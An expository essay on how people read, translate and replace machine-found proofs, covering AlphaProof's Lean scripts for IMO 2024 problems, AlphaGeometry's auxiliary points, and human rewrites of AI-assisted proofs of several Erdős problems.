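When n = −1, aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a are fractions with numerator ab + 1. The problem doesn't allow n = −1, but an n that is one less than a multiple of φ(M) behaves the same way modulo M. *AlphaProof and the IMO* adds a simpler reason to consider ab + 1. Applying Euler's theorem to both aⁿ and bⁿ requires a modulus that shares no factor with a or b, and ab + 1 is an obvious candidate.

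Once someone has thought of ab + 1, the rest is fairly routine. The essay reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high had failed on the problem in about a dozen attempts, but wrote a valid proof after a hint to work modulo ab + 1 and use Euler's theorem. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the same hint but didn't seem to use it. Chen knew of no solution that avoids ab + 1 or its prime factors.

AlphaProof found this idea too. According to the essay, its script more or less follows the simplest of the official solutions, with the two halves in reverse order. The steps match up as follows:

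| Step in the human proof | Where it is in AlphaProof's script |
| --- | --- |
| The only pair is (1, 1) | In the theorem itself, after the guess had filled the blank |
| Consider ab + 1 | In the proof, with no reason for choosing it |
| ab + 1 divides g | In the second half |
| If ab + 1 divides g, then a = b = 1 | In the first half, before there is any reason to believe that ab + 1 divides g |
| No counterpart | The induction on 12 around the whole proof |

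A patient reader who knows Lean can therefore recover the argument and put it in the usual order. The script doesn't contain Chen's thought about n = −1, so a reader with only the script would have to think of it independently.

Lean proofs need not be this hard to read. Myers wrote his own Lean proof of problem 2 during the olympiad, before Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's. His proof follows a solution from Ben Green's mark scheme and is now in mathlib's archive. Its documentation, the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q2*, opens with a one-sentence summary of the idea, and the code names the problem's condition and the intermediate facts. Another Lean user, David Renshaw, heavily cleaned up AlphaProof's script and published a video that explains it step by step.

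### Problem 6 and its long list of cases

The essay's verdict on problem 6 is less favourable. The problem concerns functions f that turn rational numbers into rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of two equations must hold:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The question is how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take as r varies, and the answer is at most 2. A full solution needs an example of a function that gives two values and a proof that no function gives more.

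Chen's example is f(x) = ⌊2x⌋ − x, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The sum f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r = 0 and −1 when r = 1/3. The condition requires only that one equation or the other hold for each x and y. Substituting the function and simplifying shows that the first holds exactly when the fractional part of 2x is at least as large as that of 2y. The second holds when it is no larger, so at least one always holds.

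Chen also explains how he found the function. He rewrote the problem in terms of h(x) = x + f(x), where either equation implies that the sum of any two values of h is also a value of h. The obvious solutions f(x) = x and f(x) = −x correspond to h(x) = 2x, whose values are all the rational numbers, and h(x) = 0, whose only value is 0. He wanted a set of values between these two, and the whole numbers were a natural guess because adding two of them always gives another. The function h(x) = ⌊2x⌋ turned out to work.

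The upper bound has a short proof, which Chen credits to Abel George Mathew. The notation x → y means that the first equation holds for x and y, so for any x and y, either x → y or y → x. When x = y the two equations are the same, so x → x always holds. We also write v(r) for f(r) + f(−r).

1. The function never takes the same value twice. Suppose f(a) = f(b), with a → b (if not, swap the names). Then f(a + f(b)) = f(a) + b. Since a → a, we also have f(a + f(a)) = f(a) + a. The left-hand sides are equal, so a = b.
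2. If s → r, then either v(r) = 0 or f(f(s)) = s + v(r). To see this, use the condition with x = s + f(r) and y = −r. Because s → r, we have f(x) = f(s) + r. The first equation then becomes f(s + v(r)) = f(s), and step 1 gives v(r) = 0. The second becomes f(f(s)) = s + v(r).
3. Suppose v(a) and v(b) are both nonzero, with a → b. Step 2 gives f(f(a)) = a + v(b). Since a → a, it also gives f(f(a)) = a + v(a). So v(a) = v(b).

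All the nonzero values of f(r) + f(−r) are therefore equal, so it takes at most two values, zero and one other. Chen doesn't explain the substitution in step 2, but a reader can see that its purpose is to make v(r) appear in the equation.

AlphaProof's proof of the upper bound looks quite different. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, it apparently proves no general fact about f, such as step 1, but applies the two equations repeatedly and works through the many cases that result. The essay calls this about as low a road as a solution could take, and adds that a mathematician would rather accept the theorem as a black box than study the proof. This is one reader's opinion, and the method did solve a problem that defeated nearly all the contestants.

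The experts' comments explain the cases in English, so a person can follow the individual steps. The essay identifies no plan behind these steps that a person could remember and reuse, and Mathew's proof does not provide one, since it is a different argument.

AlphaProof's script also has to show, with an example function, that one value is not always enough. Gowers may well have had this function for problem 6 in mind when he praised a "non-obvious construction" in a quote in Google DeepMind's announcement, but the announcement doesn't identify the construction. Chen's route through h motivates his own function, but the published accounts of AlphaProof's search give no comparable motivation for either half of its solution.

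### Prose proofs at the 2025 olympiad

In 2024, Google DeepMind was also testing a system based on Gemini that didn't need the problems translated into Lean. For the 2025 olympiad, Google and OpenAI both used systems that answered in prose. MiniMax, a rival AI company, notes in *MaxProof* that Google's system, Gemini Deep Think, reached gold-medal level.

An olympiad marker can read such an answer directly, without anyone to annotate the code. But the marker must also check every line, and a clear style is no protection against mistakes. Chen's own solution to problem 1 of the 2024 olympiad is a good example. The problem asks for which real numbers α the sum

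⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n. The answer is the even whole numbers. They work because the sum is then n(n + 1)α/2, and odd whole numbers fail at n = 2. For any other α, Chen adds or subtracts an even number, which doesn't affect divisibility by n, until α lies between −1 and 1. If α is positive, he takes the first m for which mα is at least 1. The sum up to that point is 0 + … + 0 + 1 = 1, which is not a multiple of m.

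For negative α, the notes of 26 July 2024 take the first m for which mα is at most −1, and give the sum as −(m − 1). This is wrong. If α = −1/2, then m = 2 and the sum is −1 − 1 = −2, which is a multiple of 2. The argument is easily fixed by taking the first m for which mα is strictly less than −1. The terms before it are all −1 and the last is −2, so the sum is −(m + 1), which is not a multiple of m.

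The mistake is easy to miss because the two cases look symmetric. Lean would have rejected the faulty line, so a reader of AlphaProof's solution to the same problem doesn't have to look for such errors.

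## Explaining the points AlphaGeometry adds to a diagram

Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 instead of AlphaProof for the geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad. Hubert and colleagues explain that mathlib then lacked so much of the necessary geometry, including incircles and congruence, that many such problems were impractical even to state in Lean.

AlphaGeometry's proofs are easier to check than AlphaProof's scripts, but many depend on auxiliary points, which the system adds to the diagram. A reader can agree with every line and still have no idea how anyone would have thought of the proof.

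### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of AlphaGeometry. The paper's simplest example is a triangle ABC with AB = AC, where the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. A person translates the problem into a small language with only a few kinds of fact, such as "these segments are equal" or "these four points lie on one circle".
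2. The deduction engine applies fixed rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", and repeats until nothing new appears. A second component does algebra. It writes equal ratios as AB/CD = EF/GH, takes logarithms to get log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH, and solves such linear equations together to find more equalities. It treats angles and distances similarly.
3. If the goal is still missing, the language model proposes a new point. Here it proposes D, the midpoint of BC.
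4. The engine runs again. Now AB = AC, BD = CD and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.
5. The engine has kept a record of which facts each new fact came from. Starting from the goal, the program traces these records back to the premises and discards every fact that it doesn't meet on the way.
6. The program then tries leaving out some of the added points and reruns the engine, to see whether the proof works without them.

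An added point that the proof did not need would be the counterpart of AlphaProof's induction on 12, but step 6 would remove it. For harder problems, the program repeats steps 3 and 4 up to 16 times, keeping the 512 most promising sets of constructions each time.

The finished proof lists the facts behind each deduction but gives no such support for adding the point D. That point comes from the language model, which learned to propose points from artificial examples. To make these examples, Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, used the engine to derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to its premises. Some of the resulting proofs used points that weren't needed to state the fact being proved. The team labelled these points auxiliary constructions, and about 9 million of the 100 million examples contained at least one.

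The examples contain no reasons for choosing a point, because the generator placed the points at random before there was a theorem to prove. Crisostomo's University of Bologna thesis, *A Look into AlphaGeometry* (2025), describes the model's task as closer to pattern-matching than to geometric reasoning. An added point resembles the bare witnesses that turn up in research, which also come without a reason for choosing them.

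### An unneeded premise in a 2004 problem

Tracing a proof back can also show that a premise was unnecessary. In Problem 1 of the 2004 olympiad, ABC is an acute triangle with AB ≠ AC. The circle with diameter BC meets AB at M and AC at N, and O is the midpoint of BC. The bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. The problem is to prove that the circles BMR and CNR have a common point on side BC.

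When Trinh and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry on a translation of this problem, the trace never reached the premise that O is the midpoint of BC. A short human proof shows why:

1. O is equally far from M and N, so the bisector of the angle MON is the perpendicular bisector of MN.
2. R is where this line meets the bisector of the angle at A. In any triangle AMN with AM ≠ AN, those two lines meet on the circle through A, M and N. So A, M, R and N lie on one circle, and ∠AMR + ∠ANR = 180°.
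3. Let P be the second point where the two circles in the problem meet. Opposite angles in a quadrilateral on a circle add up to 180°, so ∠BPR = 180° − ∠BMR = ∠AMR. In the same way ∠CPR = ∠ANR.
4. These angles also add up to 180°, so B, P and C lie on a line.

The point O appears only in step 1, where the only fact used about it is that OM = ON. Someone rewriting the machine's proof gets this more general theorem without extra work, because the program has already listed the premises it used.

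However, the translated problem was slightly easier than the original. The original required a point on the side BC, between B and C, while the translation required only a point on the line BC. Trinh and colleagues note that neither AlphaGeometry's solution nor the general theorem guarantees that the point lies between B and C.

### Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad

The incentre I of a triangle ABC is the centre of its incircle, the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides. In this problem AB < AC < BC. The point X lies on BC, and the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. The point Y also lies on BC, and the line through Y parallel to AB touches the incircle. (X is not C, and Y is not B.) The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The problem is to prove that

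∠KIL + ∠XPY = 180°.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry 2 solved this problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, give the time as within 30 seconds. They also explain that the problem is awkward because angle KIL, formed by the lines from the incentre to two midpoints, can't be found just by adding and subtracting the angles of the triangle.

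AlphaGeometry 2 added a single point E, the foot of the perpendicular from A to the line BI, so ∠AEB = 90°. Chervonyi and colleagues name the main pairs of similar triangles and leave most of the ratios to the reader. The half of the argument that concerns L is below. In it, α, β and γ are half the angles at A, B and C, so α + β + γ = 90°.

1. L is the midpoint of AB, the longest side of the right-angled triangle ABE. The midpoint of that side is equally far from all three corners, so LA = LE. It also follows that ∠ALE = 2β, twice the angle at B.
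2. It is a standard fact that PI = PC. Also ∠IPC = ∠APC = ∠ABC = 2β, because the last two angles stand on the same chord AC. So ALE and IPC are isosceles triangles with the same angle at the top, which makes them similar. Hence AL/AE = CP/CI.
3. The lines CI and XI bisect the angles that BC makes with two parallel tangents. Those angles add up to 180°, so their halves add up to 90° and ∠CIX = 90°. The triangle CIX therefore has a right angle at I and the angle γ at C.
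4. The triangle AEI has a right angle at E. Its angle at A is ∠BAE − ∠BAI = (90° − β) − α = γ. So AEI is similar to CIX, and AE/AI = CI/CX.
5. Multiplying the two equations gives AL/AI = CP/CX. The angles between these sides are both α, since ∠PCB = ∠PAB. So the triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and ∠AIL = ∠CXP.

(In their summary, Chervonyi and colleagues print ∠CPX instead of ∠CXP. This must be a slip. If the sides of ABC are 3, 4 and 5, then ∠AIL and ∠CXP are both about 71.6°, but ∠CPX is about 63.4°.)

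The other half of the argument shows that ∠AIK = ∠BYP. AlphaGeometry 2 does this without adding a second point, using further ratios, including those from the right-angled triangles ABE and YBI, which have the same angle at B. A person can instead repeat steps 1 to 5 with B and C exchanged, using the foot of the perpendicular from A to CI. Since X lies between B and Y, the angles CXP and BYP are two angles of the triangle PXY and add up to 180° − ∠XPY. The matching angles at I add up to ∠KIL, so ∠KIL = 180° − ∠XPY, which proves the theorem.

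### A reason for the point E

Google DeepMind writes in the caption to its diagram that E "helps give purpose to the midpoint L". A midpoint is hard to use in an argument about angles, but in step 1 the right angle opposite AB makes L the centre of a circle.

The caption describes what E does in the finished proof but doesn't give a reason to try it. Any other point on the circle with diameter AB would also make a right angle opposite AB, and L would still be the circle's centre. The caption doesn't explain why E should be on the line BI.

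The similar triangles suggest a better reason for adding E. Together, they show that A, L, E, I form a scaled mirror image of C, P, I, X, in that order. Suppose a person guesses from a careful drawing that triangles ALI and CPX are similar. The incentre I is already in the diagram, and angle CIX is a right angle, so it is natural to look for the corresponding point for triangle ALI. That point must form a right angle with A and I, with an angle of γ at A, and lie on the opposite side of AI from L. The only such point is E.

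A reader could remember this idea and rebuild the proof from it, but the idea is a reconstruction. The published accounts give no evidence that the language model arrived at E this way.

Chen gives a shorter solution, which also adds a single point. His point is T, the reflection of A in I, and he says at the outset that he adds it to get rid of the midpoints K and L:

1. K, I and L are halfway from A to C, T and B. Doubling all distances from A therefore turns ∠KIL into ∠BTC, and K and L are no longer needed.
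2. The lines AB and AC and the two tangents parallel to them form a rhombus with centre I. T is the corner opposite A, so TX is parallel to AC and TY is parallel to AB.
3. Hence ∠TYB = ∠ABC = ∠APC, which puts C, Y, T and P on one circle. In the same way B, X, T and P lie on one circle.
4. Angles on these circles give ∠ATC = ∠PYX and ∠ATB = ∠PXY. The left-hand angles make up ∠BTC, and the right-hand angles add up to 180° − ∠XPY.

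The two solutions prove the same pair of equalities, because ∠ATB = ∠AIL and ∠ATC = ∠AIK. Chen's is easier to remember, since doubling distances from A is a familiar step when a problem involves the midpoint of a side through A.

His solution shows that the problem doesn't require computation. Chervonyi and colleagues write that a human contestant would typically solve it by computation, with trigonometry or complex numbers, and they offer AlphaGeometry's solution as an example of what their geometry experts consider "superhuman creativity". They may be right about what contestants usually do, but they give no figures.

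### A proof in 110 steps

The proof of problem 4 has one unexplained point and a fairly short argument, but the argument for problem 3 of the 2015 olympiad is long. In this problem, the altitudes of an acute triangle ABC meet at H, F is the foot of the altitude from A, and M is the midpoint of BC. Points Q and K lie on the circle through A, B and C, with ∠HQA = 90° and ∠HKQ = 90°. The problem is to prove that the circle through K, Q and H touches the circle through F, K and M.

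The first AlphaGeometry solved this by adding the midpoints X of CH, Y of KM and Z of BH. Trinh and colleagues call its proofs "human-readable", and a coach of the United States olympiad team recommended full marks for its solutions to all the geometry problems from 2000 and 2015. Trinh and colleagues also concede that its basic tools are simpler than those people use, which makes its proofs harder to read.

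In *À propos d'AlphaGeometry*, Kuzniak and Vivier, who both specialise in mathematics education, tried to read the full 110-step proof. Each independently gave up at step 40, which deduces from AO = BO and BO = CO that O is the centre of the circle through A, B and C, a fact already given in the problem. They gave the first 40 steps to workshop participants, who soon gave up as well. The program constructs the point Y at the start, but the proof doesn't use it until step 103.

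Some of the trouble comes from conventions left unexplained in the proof. Step 25 is the equation ∠XMZ = ∠XO₁Z, where O₁ is the centre of the circle through K, Q and H. Kuzniak and Vivier object that the two angles add up to 180°, because M and O₁ are on opposite sides of the line XZ. But AlphaGeometry uses what Crisostomo calls full-angles, which measure the turn from one line to another and ignore half-turns, so the step is correct. Chen's notes use a similar convention, directed angles, without comment, so an experienced olympiad reader might not notice it.

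Kuzniak and Vivier also complain that the proof never uses theorems, even elementary ones such as the midline theorem, which states that the line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side. Steps 12 and 14 do apply this theorem, but without naming it. A human author would probably have named it and skipped the routine steps around it.

The two authors then asked Gemini 3 to summarise the proof. To their surprise, it produced a clear outline in four phases:

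| Steps | What they establish |
| --- | --- |
| 1–32 | A, B, C and Q lie on one circle, and M, O₁, X and Z on another |
| 33–66 | H, M and O₁ lie on a line |
| 67–100 | Similar triangles give a ratio of lengths |
| 101–110 | K lies on a line with the centres of the two circles, so the circles touch |

With this outline, Kuzniak and Vivier could connect the proof to geometry they knew. X and Z lie on the Euler circle, which passes through the midpoints of the triangle's sides and the feet of its altitudes, and they also create the parallel lines in the second phase. Y, which has a smaller role, is the midpoint of the chord KM, so the line to Y from the centre of the circle through F, K and M halves the angle at the centre. The proof uses this in step 104 to replace an angle at F with an angle at the centre.

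Even with the outline, the proof is not a good one to learn from. Kuzniak and Vivier had found their own solution of about twenty steps, using inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into straight lines. Inversion centred at H replaces the two touching circles with a circle and a line that touches it. The machine's proof has no comparable idea that a student could use on another problem. Still, in this case a summary largely removed the practical obstacle of the proof's length.

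### Why the origin of a point is harder to recover

Chervonyi and colleagues translated all 45 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 into 50 formal ones. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of these (84%), while the first version solved 27 (54%). The researchers estimate that an average gold medallist would solve 40.9. AlphaGeometry 2's engine could solve only 16 without added points, so the other 26 solutions depended on the language model.

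The model rarely finds the right point at the first attempt. It solved 2 of those 26 problems when the team used only its most likely proposal and did no further search, and 9 when the team allowed 32 varied proposals. The full system runs many searches in parallel, using several models, and shares the facts proved in each. A point therefore appears in a published proof partly because it worked where other proposals failed.

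A translator might find better clues in the three lists of facts that AlphaGeometry 2 gives its model before each proposal: those the engine can already prove, those it could also prove if the goal were true, and others that appear to hold when the program measures the diagram. People look for constructions in a similar way, by working backwards from the goal and noticing patterns in a drawing. The guess that led to E above began with such a pattern. But the lists would not show which facts led the model to its proposal.

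When AlphaGeometry adds only a few points, people can often work out at least what each one is for. In problem 3 of the 2013 olympiad, it adds only the midpoint of one arc of the triangle's circumcircle. Chervonyi and colleagues call this choice "highly unconventional" because it breaks the problem's symmetry, but they can explain that the midpoint puts four important points on one circle.

The points added for a problem from the 2009 shortlist, from which the olympiad's questions are chosen, are much harder to explain. Lines from a triangle's incentre to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles. The task is to prove that if the incentres of these three form an equilateral triangle, the original triangle is equilateral too. Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of proofs by calculation or by contradiction from an inequality, and had not expected their system to solve the problem. It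 added thirteen points, most of them centres of circles through three other points, and found a proof using only angles and ratios.

One of the thirteen added points has a clear purpose. It is the reflection of Z in the line BI, and the proof establishes that X and Z are mirror images by showing that this point is X. Chervonyi and colleagues say little about the other twelve beyond the general remark that these points help to create pairs of equal and similar triangles.

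## Replacing heavy arguments with elementary ones: Erdős problems 367, 1026 and 306

A reader who cannot find a purpose for AlphaGeometry's twelve other points may do better to look for a different proof. Similarly, when a correct proof uses more theory than its problem seems to need, the reader can either translate the proof, keeping its steps and theory, or replace part of it with a simpler argument for the same fact.

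Unlike a translation, a replacement proof may show why the theorem is true without showing how the machine's proof works. This is often enough, as with problem 124, where Brown's criterion gave a proof in a few lines and nobody needed the details of Aristotle's script.

It isn't always obvious which of the two a paper offers. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls his text a translation of Aristotle's Lean proof. For *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples* (van Doorn, Li and Tang, 2026), ChatGPT proposed the strategy, Aristotle made the argument rigorous and verified it in Lean, and people wrote all the final proofs. But a person can write every word and still keep the machine's steps, so a reader has to compare the written proof with the machine's to find out what has changed.

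### Problem 367: a shorter route to one step

Problem 367 concerns the powerful part of a number, which is the product of the prime powers in its factorisation with exponent 2 or more. For example, 12 = 2² × 3 has powerful part 4, and 10 = 2 × 5 has powerful part 1. Erdős took k consecutive numbers starting at n and multiplied their powerful parts. Primereboot's *Open-access mathematical research insights*, a copy of the problem's page on Bloom's website, records that he asked whether this product grows no faster than n², apart from factors smaller than any positive power of n. He also asked whether it stays below a constant times n².

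For two consecutive numbers the answer to both questions is yes, because a number's powerful part is never larger than the number itself. With three consecutive numbers, the product of the powerful parts can be larger. For example, 9800 = 2³ × 5² × 7² and 9801 = 3⁴ × 11² are their own powerful parts, and 9802 = 2 × 13² × 29 contributes another factor of 169.

Wouter van Doorn showed that for three numbers the product exceeds a constant times n² log n infinitely often. This refutes the second, stronger suggestion but is consistent with the first, because log n grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

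In November 2025 van Doorn had reduced this disproof to an identity that still needed a proof. The web user dwohnitmok, in *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, quotes Terence Tao's account of what happened next:

| Stage | Who did it | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prove the identity and confirm the rest of the argument | Gemini Deep Think | About 10 minutes |
| Turn the proof of the identity into a more elementary one, by hand | Tao | About half an hour |
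| Complete the formalization in Lean | Boris Alexeev, with Aristotle | Two to three hours |

Alexeev wrote the final formal statement himself, so that Aristotle could not succeed by proving something easier.

The bound n² log n has an elementary proof. The one below may differ from van Doorn's argument and from Tao's version of the missing step.

1. The equation x² − 2y² = 1 has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, beginning with x = 3, 17 and 99. In each of them y is even, so x² − 1 = 2y² is 8 times a square. Both x² − 1 and x² are therefore their own powerful parts.
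2. The Pell numbers are 1, 2, 5, 12, 29, 70, 169 and so on, each being twice the previous one plus the one before that. The third number, x² + 1, is always twice the product of two Pell numbers in neighbouring odd positions. For x = 99 it is 2 × 29 × 169.
3. Write Pₘ for the Pell number in position m. For odd m, P₅ₘ = Pₘ(64Pₘ⁴ − 40Pₘ² + 5). If 5 divides Pₘ, it also divides the bracket, so P₅ₘ has at least one more factor of 5. Since P₃ = 5, it follows that 25 divides P₁₅, 125 divides P₇₅, and so on.
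4. Choose x so that one of these Pell numbers divides x² + 1. Each time the position grows fivefold, so does the guaranteed power of 5. Pell numbers grow exponentially, so the position is roughly proportional to log n, where n = x² − 1. The third powerful part is therefore at least a constant times log n.

A specialist might derive step 3 from the theory of p-adic numbers, in which a number counts as small if a high power of a chosen prime p divides it. That theory shows that other odd primes behave the same way. The formula for P₅ₘ proves only the case the problem needs, but anyone can check it by algebra.

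Tao's rewrite is partly a translation of Gemini's proof and partly a replacement for it. He started from that proof, so his version may well keep its plan, but he used more elementary methods. His version is enough for the disproof, though Gemini's heavier one might still be worth keeping for Erdős's related questions about cubes and higher powers, where a shortcut for squares may not work.

### Problem 1026: two proofs of one inequality

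Problem 1026 grew out of a 1935 theorem by Erdős and George Szekeres that every sequence of more than k² different numbers contains an increasing or decreasing subsequence with more than k terms. (A subsequence may skip terms but keeps their order.) The problem concerns the sum of the subsequence's terms instead of their number.

In December 2025, Aristotle produced a Lean proof of this version of problem 1026: if a sequence of k² different positive numbers adds up to T, some increasing or decreasing subsequence adds up to at least T/k. Tao's blog post on the problem then describes a human reading of that proof, an alternative proof and a link to packing squares.

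The sequence 2, 1, 4, 3 has k = 2 and T = 10. By the theorem, the best sum is at least 5, and the decreasing subsequence 4, 3 gives 7. The bound is nearly exact for 102, 101, 104, 103, where the best sum is 207 out of 410.

Squares give a short proof:

1. For each term x, let a be the largest sum of an increasing subsequence that ends at x, and let b be the largest sum of a decreasing one. Draw a square of side x with its top right corner at the point (a, b).
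2. Compare two terms. If the later one is larger, it can extend any increasing subsequence that ends at the earlier one, so its square lies entirely to the right. If the later one is smaller, its square lies entirely above. The squares therefore never overlap.
3. Let S be the largest sum of any increasing or decreasing subsequence. All the squares fit inside a square of side S, so the sum of the x² is at most S².
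4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, T² is at most k² times the sum of the x². So T² ≤ k²S², and S ≥ T/k.

For 2, 1, 4, 3, the corners are at (2, 2), (1, 3), (6, 4) and (5, 7). The four squares have a total area of 4 + 1 + 16 + 9 = 30 and fit inside a square of side 7.

The theorem also follows from the 1935 theorem. The proof replaces the term 4 with 16 different numbers very close to 4, arranged so that no increasing or decreasing subsequence of them has more than 4 terms. It replaces 3 with 9 numbers and 2 with 4 numbers in the same way, and leaves 1 unchanged. The new sequence has 30 terms, which is more than 5², so it contains an increasing or decreasing subsequence of at least 6 terms. At most 4 of those come from the group around 4, at most 3 from the group around 3, and so on. The original terms whose groups it uses therefore add up to at least 6, and they are also in increasing or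 decreasing order. Larger groups in the same proportions handle fractions and give the same general inequality as the squares.

The number 30 is an area in the first proof and a count of terms in the second. The first proof connects the theorem to square packing, because any upper bound on the total side length of squares packed inside a larger square, with sides parallel to its sides, gives a theorem about sequences. Cauchy–Schwarz gives one such bound, and a sharper one would give a sharper theorem. The second proof shows that the new theorem is the old one with each term repeated according to its size, which is easy to remember.

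Anyone who knows either proof can believe the theorem without relying on Aristotle's script. But a proof explains the script only if its steps match the script's, as the human solution to problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad matched AlphaProof's.

### Problem 306: keeping the method and changing the construction

Problem 306 asks which fractions are sums of different terms of the form 1/(pq), where p and q are different primes. For example,

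1/3 = 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/15.

The denominator of such a sum, in lowest terms, is always squarefree, which means that no prime divides it twice, so 1/4 is impossible. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether every positive fraction with a squarefree denominator is possible. Even the number 1 is not easy to write this way. Simons Foundation's *New Erdős Paper Solves Egyptian Fraction Problem* (2015) gives a sum of 48 terms that equals 1.

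In June 2026, Shisheng Li (not van Doorn's co-author of that surname) proved part of the conjecture by induction in *Every natural number is a sum of distinct semiprime unit fractions* (Li, 2026). Li began with the first ten primes and the 45 products of two of them. A computer confirmed that sums of the reciprocals of these products give every fraction with denominator 6,469,693,230 (the product of the ten primes) between about 0.159 and 0.794. Each further prime moves this range upwards, and the ranges overlap, so they eventually reach every whole number. But the lower end also rises, so the proof misses small fractions whose denominators have a large prime factor, although Li could handle everything from 1/5 upwards.

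Yuren Tang then released the first proof of the full conjecture, as a Lean development that assumes two published estimates about primes. Li (2026) writes in *Unit Fractions with Semiprime Denominators* that the proof uses the circle method, which he had tried without success. Reading Tang's source code convinced him that the method could work, and he used its framework in a simpler proof of his own. Li credits the development to Tang and doesn't mention whether AI helped to find it, so it shouldn't be called a machine-found proof. He does write that AI tools contributed substantially to the construction, experiments and writing for his simpler proof.

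#### How the method counts solutions

The method proves that a solution exists by counting solutions and showing that the count isn't zero. In the example above, the candidates are the eight subsets of {1/6, 1/10, 1/15}, and the target is 1/3.

1. For each subset, take the difference between its sum and the target. Multiplied by 30, it is a whole number. For the subset {1/6, 1/10}, the difference is −2/30.
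2. For each of 30 consecutive whole numbers h, called frequencies, draw an arrow of length 1 and turn it through h times the difference, where 1 means a full turn.
3. If the difference is a whole number, all 30 arrows point the same way. Otherwise they cancel out. Averaging the arrows over all frequencies therefore counts exactly those subsets whose sum differs from the target by a whole number.
4. The three fractions add up to less than 1, so a subset that differs from the target by a whole number must equal it.

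For a general target, Li first divides it into many equal parts, each at most 1/400, and represents them with separate sets of primes. He then chooses a large number y and pairs small primes with much larger ones. The small primes are 2, those that divide the target's denominator, and all those between y² and 2y². He adds large primes from y⁸ upward, going no further than y⁹, and stops when half the total of all the reciprocals is just below the target.

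At frequency 0 all the arrows point the same way, which adds a positive amount to the count. The proof has to show that the other frequencies don't cancel it.

#### The step that Li replaced

For each frequency h, Li makes a table with a row for every small prime v and a column for every large prime u. Each entry is the absolute value of cos(πh/(uv)), and the product of all the entries is the size of that frequency's contribution. A frequency is therefore harmless if enough entries are below 1.

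By the Chinese remainder theorem, choosing h amounts to choosing a remainder for every prime in the table. If all the remainders come from one integer M of size at most y⁷, then h is M. Li pairs M with −M and shows that each pair contributes a positive amount. If the small primes' remainders come from such an M but some large prime's does not, the mismatch appears at no fewer than half of the primes between y² and 2y², and the contribution is tiny.

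In the remaining frequencies, the small primes' remainders come from no such M. Tang's development deals with this difficulty by what Li calls anchor synchronisation. It pairs primes within an "anchor" set and uses those pairs to force the set's remainders to come from a single integer. Li has no pairs among his small primes, and uses a short argument about one column instead:

1. Suppose every entry in the column of u is extremely close to 1. Then each h/(uv) is within 1/(8y²) of a whole number.
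2. So for each v, h differs from a multiple of uv by an integer J of size at most uv/(8y²). Since v is at most 2y², J is at most u/4 in size.
3. All these integers J leave the same remainder as h on division by u. Any two of them differ by at most u/2, so they must be equal.
4. Their common value is an integer M that gives the right remainder for every small prime. The row for the prime 2 shows that M is at most y⁷/4 in size.

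So if there is no such M, every column contains an entry slightly short of 1. The loss in one column is about 1/y⁴, up to a constant, but there are so many columns that their combined contribution shrinks like e^(−cy⁴) for some positive c. The small primes have at most 2b × 16^(y²) possible remainder patterns, where b is the target's denominator. For large y, the combined contribution is small enough to more than offset the number of patterns.

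| Part of the proof | Tang's development, as Li describes it | Li's proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting solutions | An average over frequencies | The same |
| Pairs of primes | Blocks with pairs inside them | Small primes with much larger ones only |
| Remainders of the small primes | Anchor synchronisation | The one-column argument and a count of patterns |
| Main contribution | A Gaussian approximation | Pairs of positive terms |
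| Facts assumed in Lean | Two estimates by Rosser and Schoenfeld | One inequality of Ramanujan |

Li's own Lean formalization is about 3,000 lines long and follows his paper statement by statement. He did not independently verify Tang's development, and the comparison in the table is based on his reading of it.

Li's paper supersedes his June result, since it covers every case without the large computation. But it gives no practical way to find a representation, because Li doesn't calculate how large y has to be. The paper is also only partly useful as a guide to Tang's proof. It explains why counting with frequencies works and how the target enters the count, but it removes anchor synchronisation, the step Li considers the technical core. Anyone who wants to use that step on a problem without such a wide gap between two sets of primes still has to learn it from Tang's code.

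## Turning a Lean proof into a paper: Erdős problem 728

In January 2026, Sothanaphan wrote up a Lean proof of Erdős problem 728. He kept the machine's steps and put them into prose, unlike Li, who read Tang's Lean code and then replaced its hardest step. A table in Sothanaphan's paper matches its lemmas to the Lean file, so readers can check what changed in the rewriting.

The problem is about factorials and comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus. The goal is to find how large the gap k = a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10 have a gap of 2. They meet the condition because 10! × 2! = 7,257,600 is exactly 12 times 7! × 5! = 604,800.

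Without further conditions the question is trivial. If a = n, both sides equal n! × b!, and the gap is b, which can be any size.

### From a chatbot's argument to a paper

On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle, based on an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem was vaguely worded on Bloom's website, and the proof settled only one reading of it. Users of the website's forum agreed to call the proof a partial result and worked out which version Erdős probably had in mind.

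The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be strengthened to prove that version. The reply was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a second Lean proof from the new argument. Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle on that proof to simplify it, and Sothanaphan worked from the resulting third Lean file.

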